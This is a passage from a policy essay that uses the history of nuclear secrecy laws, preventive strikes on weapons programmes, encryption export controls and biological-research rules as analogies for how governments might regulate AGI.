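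A more modest agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, came in 1968, after Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. The treaty, in force since 1970, recognises only the five states that had exploded a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. The other members promise never to acquire a bomb and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian plants. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

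The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no penalties, and a member can leave on three months' notice. A state that cheats risks sanctions, and some governments have bombed other countries' nuclear sites rather than rely on the treaty. The treaty also doesn't make nuclear weapons work by private groups a crime. The UN Security Council first ordered every state to outlaw such work in 2004, in Resolution 1540.

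### The *Progressive* case

The idea that information can be born secret faced its hardest test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews, and *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government sued under a section of the Atomic Energy Act, still listed on FindLaw, that lets courts issue orders to prevent violations.

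The government argued that the article contained restricted data, regardless of where Morland had got the information. In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the article alone, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he preferred delaying the article to risking a nuclear war.

The ban lasted about six months. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. In practice one outsider had defeated the secrecy rule, much as one laboratory in Paris had defeated Szilard's plan forty years earlier. No appeal court ever decided whether the government can own an idea that a private citizen has worked out for himself,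 so the rule remains in force and its constitutionality is unsettled.

### What a bomb-builder risks today

The table gives the main penalties in current federal law. The last column shows whether an offence appears in the US Code's list of federal crimes of terrorism.

| Offence | Prison term | On the terrorism list? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to develop, making or possessing an atomic weapon (42 USC 2122 and 2272) | 25 years to life; 30 years to life for using it, trying to, or threatening to while possessing it; life if someone dies | Yes |
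| Building or running a nuclear facility without a licence (42 USC 2131 and 2272) | Up to 10 years; up to life with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | No |
| Disclosing restricted data (42 USC 2274) | Up to 10 years with reason to believe that someone will use it for such a purpose; up to life with that intent | No |
| Stealing nuclear material, or handling it illegally and dangerously (18 USC 831) | Up to 20 years; up to life for knowingly causing a death | Yes |
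| Helping a "foreign terrorist power" with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (18 USC 832) | Up to 20 years | Yes |

Sabotaging nuclear facilities and committing "acts of nuclear terrorism" are also on the list. But a listed offence counts as terrorism only if the offender meant to intimidate or coerce the government, or to retaliate against it. A physicist who secretly built an atomic bomb would get at least 25 years in prison whatever his motive, but he would legally be a terrorist only if he had one of those aims, such as blackmailing Congress.

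The terrorist label would make little difference to the physicist, because the usual maximum sentence for supporting a listed terrorist group is 20 years, which is less than the minimum sentence for making an atomic weapon.

Congress added that minimum in December 2004, according to the amendment notes in the US Code. It did so in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, a response to the attacks of September 2001. Before then, a person who made an atomic weapon without intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced at most ten years in prison. The Act also extended the ban to people outside the United States, made it a crime to take part in developing a weapon, and added the atomic weapons offence to the list of terrorism offences. The long fixed sentences therefore came from a fear that terrorists would get the bomb, whereas the state monopoly and the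 secrecy were a result of Hiroshima.

The 2004 Act also made it a crime to help a foreign terrorist power. The term covers countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism as well as designated terrorist groups, according to FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 832*. An engineer who works on such a country's nuclear weapons therefore commits a crime even if its government employs him. Congress had applied the terrorist label to a state's weapons programme, though American courts can punish only the people they can reach.

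In an emergency involving nuclear materials, the US Code's *Title 18* allows the Attorney General to ask the armed forces to help arrest people and search property inside the United States. American law normally bars the military from this work.

### How far does the comparison with AGI go?

The US government took over work on the bomb before it restricted anyone else, and it passed its first atomic law a year after the world had seen the weapon used. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case, since one different event might have changed that outcome. They are more confident in what the case shows about how officials form beliefs and make decisions.

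The clearest difference from AGI is that states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies lead in AI. Congress could forbid private ownership of plutonium in 1946 because hardly any business needed it. The chips that train frontier models are also scarce and expensive, but businesses use them for many other things. A law against AGI would therefore have to distinguish building AGI from other uses of the same chips, and a state monopoly would mean taking data centres away from some of the richest companies in the world. A government that wanted to avoid that would do better to license companies, as the United States did in 1954, than to copy the 1946 monopoly.

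There has also been no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima. The Hugging Face break-in was far less serious than the destruction of a city. Anyone could see why an atomic bomb was dangerous, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe describe the risk of an AI accident as harder to grasp and more dependent on theory. A legislature might still act on warnings alone, but in the nuclear case warnings led to a weapons programme, and the special criminal law came only after the bomb had been used.

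Rival governments would also find it harder to check on one another's AI work than on nuclear programs. Nuclear tests are easy to detect from abroad, and inspectors can track uranium without disrupting much other industry. A nuclear power also gains little from extra bombs once it is sure it can retaliate, which may have made it easier for some states to accept limits. AI has no obvious point beyond which further advances bring little gain.

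Still, AGI shares several of the conditions that led to the atomic laws. The science moves quickly, great powers are competing, and influential people think human survival may be at stake. Research is also less open than it was when Zaidi and Dafoe made their comparison in 2021, because the leading companies now keep secret many details of how they train their best models. A government that wanted secrecy would therefore have less published work to worry about than the Atomic Energy Commission did after the Smyth report.

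Governments may find it easier to repeat the 1941 decision to pursue the bomb than the 1946 law that restricted private work on atomic energy. A government that became convinced AGI was possible, and that a rival was close to it, might want its own before it thought about forbidding anyone else's. The leading domestic company would then become a contractor, and its engineers would work under rules like those Groves imposed. The people who had warned about the danger earliest might not be welcome in the project. Szilard, for example, failed to get a post after the war at a new government laboratory, where he wanted to work on peaceful uses of atomic energy, largely because of Groves's influence.

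## How often have states attacked foreign weapons programmes, and did it work?

States have mostly used diplomacy and trade controls to try to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons, but a few have used sabotage or bombing. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They then used statistics to work out what made a country a likely target.

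States have rarely attacked foreign nuclear programmes. They did so sixteen times between 1942 and 2007, counting only attacks meant to delay another country's acquisition of nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes many of these attacks, along with at least six governments that seriously considered attacking but did not.

Most of the attacks took place during wars. The earliest target was the Norsk Hydro plant in German-occupied Norway, which made the heavy water that Germany needed for its reactors. A British commando raid failed in 1942, Allied bombing in November 1943 set production back by a few months, and in 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. In 1991 American aircraft damaged several Iraqi nuclear plants, but many bombs missed, and some plants escaped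 damage because the Americans didn't know about them.

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes up to January 2012, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. They presumably treat the American missile attack on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993 as a continuation of the Gulf War.

A country was more likely to be attacked if it had a history of violent conflict with the would-be attacker, a highly autocratic government, or foreign policy interests far from the attacker's own. Israel had fought Iraq in 1948 and 1973 before it bombed an Iraqi reactor. It did not attack Algeria, which was unfriendly and may have wanted a bomb, and Fuhrmann thinks this was partly because the two had never fought a major war. He also points out that every non-nuclear state attacked was undemocratic, while nobody bombed Australia,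 Britain, France or India when they considered or built nuclear weapons. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but sixteen attacks are still not many to generalise from.

The study also found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred states. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons leaders gave for deciding against attacks. Part of the explanation may be that the data include plans as well as attacks. A president who asks for a plan but drops it after seeing how the enemy might retaliate has still "seriously considered" an attack. The result is therefore better evidence of which programmes leaders want to stop than of which they are willing to attack.

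### Talk of preventive war, 1945–50

While only the United States had the atomic bomb, some prominent people wanted it to attack the Soviet Union, or at least threaten to, before the Soviets could build their own. John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the Manhattan Project, favoured a surprise first strike. Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher, preferred an ultimatum. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper in the US Defense Department's online reading room, also links Winston Churchill with this idea.

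Russell wanted the United States to lead a confederation with an armed force strong enough to keep the peace. He would give the Soviet Union time to consider joining. If it still refused, he thought war would be justified and a pretext "would not be difficult to find".

Philosophers still argue about whether this counts as advocating preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* defends him on the grounds that he proposed a conditional threat to prevent war and never called for an immediate attack. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that he did publicly support a form of it. The distinction matters for judging Russell's character, but the Soviet Union would have faced a risk of attack either way, since the threat could only work if the Americans were prepared to carry it out. Russell dropped the policy in the 1950s, once both sides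 had hydrogen bombs, and began asking neutral countries to mediate.

No American or British government adopted either proposal. At first the United States had only a few bombs, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading western Europe. Truman also expected the American monopoly to last, so an attack did not seem urgent.

The Soviet test of August 1949 removed that last reason, and talk of preventive war revived. In April 1950 Truman's planners advised against it. They expected that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet Union surrender and would leave it able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war that June.

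### Kennedy, Johnson and the Chinese bomb

An attack on China looked more practical. In 1963 China had no bomb, and President Kennedy believed it had only a couple of important plants. One of his officials recalled him saying it "wouldn't be too hard" if an anonymous aeroplane could somehow destroy them.

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show that American officials seriously considered acting against China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, sent civilian officials a list of ways to put pressure on China, ranging from propaganda, sabotage and blockade to air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, attached a note calling open force "unrealistic", though he thought it would be more likely to succeed if the Soviet Union went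 along with it.

So in July Kennedy told his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China himself or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, because the countries that shouted loudest were the ones without them. He was also in a bitter quarrel with China and could hardly be seen plotting with the United States against another communist state.

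Taiwan was keener, and in September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its ruler, came to Washington to propose dropping commandos on the Chinese plants. The failed invasion of Cuba two years earlier had embarrassed Kennedy, and he asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach a place as remote as Baotou without being shot down. The CIA and Taiwan agreed to study the idea. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, then suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same plants, probably because the conventional plan needed so many flights.

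All this planning started before any civilian official had analysed in detail what an attack would achieve. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in October 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, since the United States could strike China and China could not strike back at American territory. In April 1964 he estimated that an attack would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and he warned that the United States might not have found all the targets.

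American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a nuclear fuel plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. But China was making its bomb from uranium enriched at a plant in Lanzhou. Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant was unfinished and perhaps impossible to finish, but it had already produced suitable uranium by mid-January 1964. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have missed the source of the uranium.

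On 15 September 1964, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China test a nuclear weapon rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone, though they kept the option open in case war broke out. Ten days later his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, sounded out the Soviet ambassador about China's nuclear programme, without success. Johnson was running on a peace platform in an election only weeks away, and he wanted to keep the conflict in Vietnam from becoming a war with China.

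China tested its bomb on 16 October. It did not become the reckless nuclear power that Kennedy had feared, and Burr and Richelson think an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good.

Several other governments have considered attacks and held back. Fuhrmann describes these cases:

| Would-be attacker | Target | When | What stood in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona | 1967 | Israel struck first and destroyed Egypt's air force |
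| Soviet Union | A South African nuclear plant | 1970s | The United States would not help |
| India, hoping for Israeli help | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | 1982 to 1987 | Fear of international condemnation, among other reasons |
| United States | North Korean nuclear plants | 1994 | The likely cost of a war, and then a diplomatic deal |

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved an attack on Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered hitting Indian nuclear plants during the 1984 crisis, so an Indian raid might well have started a war.

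### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought its Osirak reactor from France, officially for peaceful research, and international inspectors monitored it. Iranian jets slightly damaged it in September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to bring about another Holocaust.

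The raid seems to have worked in the narrow sense that Iraq lost its most important nuclear plant and France refused to keep helping the programme. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and if Iraq had tried to make it secretly, its supplier would probably have noticed and cut off the fuel.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the raid triggered a covert nuclear weapons programme that had not existed before. The new programme had to use a slower and more difficult method, and Iraq ran it very inefficiently. Even so, ten years later Iraq was almost able to build a bomb.

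Defenders of the raid can fairly argue that Saddam might have started such a programme anyway, particularly during a long war with Iran. But if he had, he would have been more likely to rely on a French reactor that inspectors visited. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center warns that bombing can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, which fits what happened in Iraq. American planners in 1991 did not know where all the new plants were. Dismantling the programme took defeat in the Gulf War and years of intrusive inspections.

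### Syria, 2007

Israel's second raid had a better result. In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which Syria was building in secret with North Korean help and had not yet switched on. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the bombing would be easy but declined because attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback".

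Few leaders condemned Israel for the attack, and Syria did not retaliate. Israel said nothing officially about it for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to play it down. The Syrians bulldozed the site, apparently to hide what had been there, and never replaced the reactor.

Syria was an unusually easy case. Its programme had a single key plant and depended on a foreign supplier. Because the reactor was secret, the government could not complain about the attack without raising awkward questions. Israel also struck before the reactor held used fuel that could have spread radiation. Syria was in a civil war within four years, so it is hard to know how much of the programme's later inactivity was due to the raid.

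### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Iran spread its nuclear work over many sites and built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. Fuhrmann and Kreps suggested that Iran had probably learned from the attacks on Iraq and Syria. Iran also had the engineers to rebuild without much foreign help.

The first major attack on the Iranian programme was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel made it, though neither has officially admitted doing so. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz, damaging them while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran took about 1,000 centrifuges out of service. The setback was temporary, and Iran was soon enriching more uranium than before. It did not respond with military force, although American prosecutors later charged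 hackers linked to its government with attacks on American banks.

In their 2012 article, Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that Israel or the United States would bomb Iran, because neither had fought an open war with it and a raid seemed unlikely to accomplish much. The first condition changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran twice exchanged direct fire. Israel also damaged Iran's air defences that year and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to retaliate.

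On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American bombers dropped the largest conventional bombs in their arsenal on Fordow and Natanz, and missiles hit a third site at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. The fighting killed roughly a thousand people in Iran and about thirty in Israel, compared with eleven at Osirak.

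President Trump said the American strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. These estimates describe damage to buildings and machines, but before the attack Iran also had over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards, inspectors could not establish where it was. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency within days, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before the bombing.

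The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, this time also targeting its leadership, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired on Israel and on Gulf states that host American forces, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the world's oil. Fuhrmann had named closure of the strait as one of the consequences American officials would have to weigh. The two governments probably would not have risked these consequences by going back to war eight months after the strikes of June 2025 if those strikes had settled the problem.

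### When states attack, and by what means

Hostility makes leaders want to attack, but the target's ability to retaliate strongly influences whether they do. When they were attacked, Syria could do little in return and Iraq was busy fighting Iran. North Korea had artillery within range of Seoul, and the United States decided against attacking. Iran's missiles and allied militias probably protected it for years, and the large attacks came after those defences had weakened.

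A target's own nuclear weapons are even better protection. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear plants during border fighting in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, when Israel was widely believed to have the bomb, but Iraq was already under attack by an American-led coalition, and its missiles missed by a wide margin.

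A would-be attacker therefore has reason to strike early, and past results support this. Peacetime raids hit programmes that were years from a bomb and caused modest delays. Wartime attacks caused less delay because they often missed or lacked good intelligence. But an early attack is also the hardest to justify in law, and the attacker is most likely to be wrong about what the target intends. Israel could not prove in 1981 that Osirak was meant for weapons. If a government waits for proof, the important plant may already be under a mountain, as the Americans found in Iran.

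Sabotage appeals to leaders who want a delay without a war. In his 1964 study, Robert Johnson called covert action the "most politically feasible" way to attack the Chinese programme, as long as the United States could deny involvement. The victim of a deniable attack can also choose to ignore it. Stuxnet killed few people, if any, whereas open attacks on Iran led to two wars. But sabotage usually does less damage. Johnson expected a hundred-man team to cripple a Chinese plant without destroying it, and he thought several teams would struggle to hit separate plants at nearly the same time.

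## What happened with cryptography, biology and other feared technologies?

Nuclear weapons may not be typical of feared technologies. American officials tried to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands, and many governments have tried to keep dangerous germs away from people who would use them as weapons. Most of the encryption controls collapsed within a decade of the internet becoming popular. The germ controls have lasted, largely because they don't restrict ordinary biology.

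### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone but soldiers, spies and diplomats used strong encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without agreeing on a key beforehand. Online shopping and banking now depend on it. But the idea worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government.

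An NSA employee unofficially warned an engineering institute that a talk by Hellman's group might break export law. The researchers consulted their university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Officials then sought the same kind of "born secret" control that they claimed over atomic research, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). The NSA hoped that a committee of academics would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee suggested only that authors voluntarily show the agency their papers.

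Export law worked better, because it let officials hold back encryption inside the United States without asking Congress to ban it. The government classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer, and approval could take months. Violators risked up to ten years in prison. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and didn't want the expense of two versions of every product, so its customers at home often got the weaker export version too.

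The controls depended mainly on the length of the key, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Under a 1992 deal, companies could get quick approval for products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer of the time could break in about a month. The same computer would have needed 65,536 times as long to break a 56-bit key.

### Phil Zimmermann and Daniel Bernstein

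Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that encrypted email with much longer keys than the rules allowed. It appeared on the internet in June 1991 and soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors in California began investigating him in 1993 for exporting a munition. His lawyer told The Irish Times that he had given the program to friends as a political statement and never deliberately exported it (*Zimmermann case dropped*).

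MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government did not object. In January 1996 the prosecutors wrote to Zimmermann's lawyer that they would not charge his client. They gave no reason, and one of them stressed that the law had not changed. The lawyer's news release quotes the letter (Dubois, 1996).

By then the rules had become hard to defend. The State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a book on cryptography but not a floppy disk containing the code printed in it (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History?*, 2015). Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked whether he could publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. Officials told him it was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the code, his academic paper about it or even a plain-English description of the method. They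 later dropped the requirement for the paper.

Bernstein sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two judges to one. The majority held that people use source code to express ideas to one another and that the licensing system was a form of censorship before publication. The government had argued that encryption could hide the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. The majority accepted that the government had a keen interest in slowing the spread of encryption, but objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy and that no court could review the refusal.

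The court soon withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government changed its export rules and the rehearing never took place. Diffie and Landau think officials were glad to avoid a possible defeat in the Supreme Court. The *Progressive* case over the hydrogen bomb had ended in much the same way.

### Why the security case lost

The Clinton administration retreated in stages:

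- In November 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's milder export controls.
- For 1997 and 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", which would give the authorities a way to read encrypted messages.
- In September 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products.
- In January 2000 it allowed exports of any key length to most buyers after a technical review, except in countries it listed as sponsors of terrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

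Officials had also tried to offer the public strong encryption that the government could still read. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government held a copy of every key. Few people wanted the chip, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in it.

Money was probably the biggest reason for the retreat. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute predicted that the controls would cost American business between $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. The institute had supported Bernstein in court, so its figure deserves some suspicion, but American companies did face foreign competition. Researchers at George Washington University counted more than 500 foreign companies making or selling encryption products in nearly 70 countries. By 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House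 of Representatives, and Vice President Al Gore wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign. Even the military wanted to buy commercial software, which would be secure enough only if companies had a reason to build strong encryption into it.

Easy copying made the controls less useful as well as more expensive. Anyone abroad who had the source code of an American program could add encryption to it. Free speech claims also mattered. No court gave Bernstein a lasting victory, but the risk of losing gave officials a reason to accept weaker controls.

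Diffie and Landau say the government did use the fear of terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles to justify its encryption policy, and that this backfired. Police want to read particular suspects' messages with a court order, while the NSA wanted to sift huge amounts of foreign traffic, so the intelligence agencies lost interest in the policy as it came to suit the police. After the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the White House nor other members of Congress joined him, and he gave up within weeks.

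Diffie worked for a computer company that stood to gain from freer exports, and Kehl and colleagues wrote their history to argue against new controls. But Diffie and Landau concede that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. It failed when ordinary businesses began to need what the government was trying to withhold.

### How biologists restrained themselves

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists publicly called for a halt to certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

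About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed to restart most recombinant DNA research with precautions that matched the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its federal grants, but there were no criminal penalties. Congress considered several bills to regulate the research but passed none.

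The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was less trusting and temporarily stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard. But no disaster followed anywhere, officials began relaxing the national guidelines before the end of the decade, and genetic engineering became an industry.

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. They were dealing with accidents by well-meaning people who depended on government grants, and neither is true of someone trying to start an epidemic.

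### The ban on biological weapons

Governments restricted biological weapons through a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) groups it with agreements, beginning with those on nuclear weapons, that restrict a technology's spread in peacetime as well as its use in war.

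Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. The treaty has no list of banned germs, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Members must also ban such weapons in their own laws. Britain did so in 1974, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, and the United States followed in 1990.

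The United States gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet leaders blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty had no inspectors to check their claim.

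States have used force over biological weapons too. The United States and Britain justified their invasion of Iraq in 2003 partly by claiming that Saddam Hussein had such weapons. Investigators later found no stockpiles.

### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect with money, trained scientists and a leader, Shoko Asahara, who predicted the end of the world. Its members tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from the roof of their building in Tokyo, but they had grown a harmless strain used in vaccines. They had more success with the nerve gas sarin, which killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least thirteen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

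Japan's parliament outlawed making or possessing sarin within weeks of the Aum Shinrikyo sect's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. Courts convicted the sect's leaders of murder, and in 2018 the state hanged its founder, Shoko Asahara, and twelve followers. The United States put Aum on its list of foreign terrorist organisations in 1997. But a Japanese commission refused that year to dissolve the sect under a law against subversion, and its successors still exist under surveillance. Nobody tried to ban chemistry in general, and the authorities punished Aum mainly for the killings.

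American law tightened in a similar way. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, bought plague bacteria by post. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he had ordered them. Congress responded with a 1996 counter-terrorism law that included rules for transferring "select agents", germs and toxins listed as especially dangerous.

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to journalists and two senators. Five people died and seventeen others fell ill. Within weeks Congress made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that peaceful purposes could not reasonably justify. It also barred certain people, including felons and most citizens of countries the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, from handling select agents. A 2002 law required laboratories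 to register and their staff to pass FBI checks. Unregistered owners face up to five years in prison, even if they planned no harm.

The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. If the FBI was right, the new system would have licensed the attacker. More than 200 universities, companies and government laboratories have been registered in recent years, and they can legally do work with germs for which an unregistered person could go to prison.

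### The artist with a home laboratory

Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, used harmless bacteria in exhibits about biotechnology. In May 2004 his wife died in her sleep of heart failure. He called 911, and the police noticed his laboratory equipment. FBI agents detained him, searched his house in protective suits and investigated him under the biological weapons law.

The grand jury indicted Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist who had ordered the bacteria for him, for mail and wire fraud over a $256 purchase, with no weapons charge. The charges carried up to twenty years in prison. Ferrell, who was ill, pleaded guilty to a minor offence. A judge threw out the case against Kurtz in April 2008, almost four years after the search.

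The law eventually protected Kurtz, because he had a peaceful purpose and no listed germs. But a frightened government can do a lot of damage to someone before the legal definition helps him. Zimmermann had also spent three years under investigation without being charged.

### Experiments that make germs more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States disclosed that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The teams said this would help the world prepare for a natural pandemic, but critics feared it had made a human-caused one more likely.

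An American advisory board first asked the researchers to leave details out of their two papers, then changed its mind, and both were published in 2012. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal, much as American officials had told Bernstein to get one for Snuffle.

The US government has mostly used funding to control research that makes potential pandemic germs more dangerous. It stopped paying for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014 and started again in December 2017 under a new review process. The Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory accident in Wuhan, made political opposition to the research much stronger. Florida banned it in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until his officials had written a stricter policy,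 which he ordered them to finish within 120 days. They missed the deadline. Violators of his order could lose federal research grants for up to five years, but the order did not make the experiments a federal crime, and it left privately funded work to a later plan.

### When great powers agree that humanity is in danger

The cases so far mostly concern what governments did at home. The political scientist Nathan Alexander Sears studied why states so often fail to act together against threats to everyone, in a dissertation he defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

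Sears examined attempts at "macrosecuritisation", meaning securitisation in which the thing in danger is all of humanity. He counted an attempt as a failure if the states' response was not enough to reduce or remove the danger. Four of his ten cases were at least partial successes:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| At least partial success | Nuclear proliferation; biological weapons; nuclear winter (the fear that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight); the ozone hole |
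| Failure | International control of atomic energy; a ban on nuclear weapons; global warming; the climate emergency; biodiversity loss; artificial intelligence |

In the abstract reproduced by *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argues that the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree or compete. Each leader hears one argument that humanity needs protection and states must restrain themselves together, and another that the nation needs protection, mainly from a rival who gets ahead. Attempts at joint restraint fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat". Sears thought three things determined which argument prevails: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups influence the government, and what leaders personally believe about the threat.

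The 40 per cent success rate is a rough figure, partly because the ten cases are not fully independent. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Some classifications are also open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a colleague, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success, given how extensively the Soviet Union violated it. Counting it as a failure would cut the rate to 30 per cent. Belfield also suggests adding the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a success, though the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter and find that no attempt on nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded.

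A failure in Sears's sense can include government action that goes well beyond ordinary regulation. International control of atomic energy failed, and the great powers responded with secrecy and an arms race. His coding of AI as a failure is therefore compatible with harsh national measures, but it suggests that states would aim them at one another before they agreed to stop anybody building AGI.

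### Which technology does AGI resemble?

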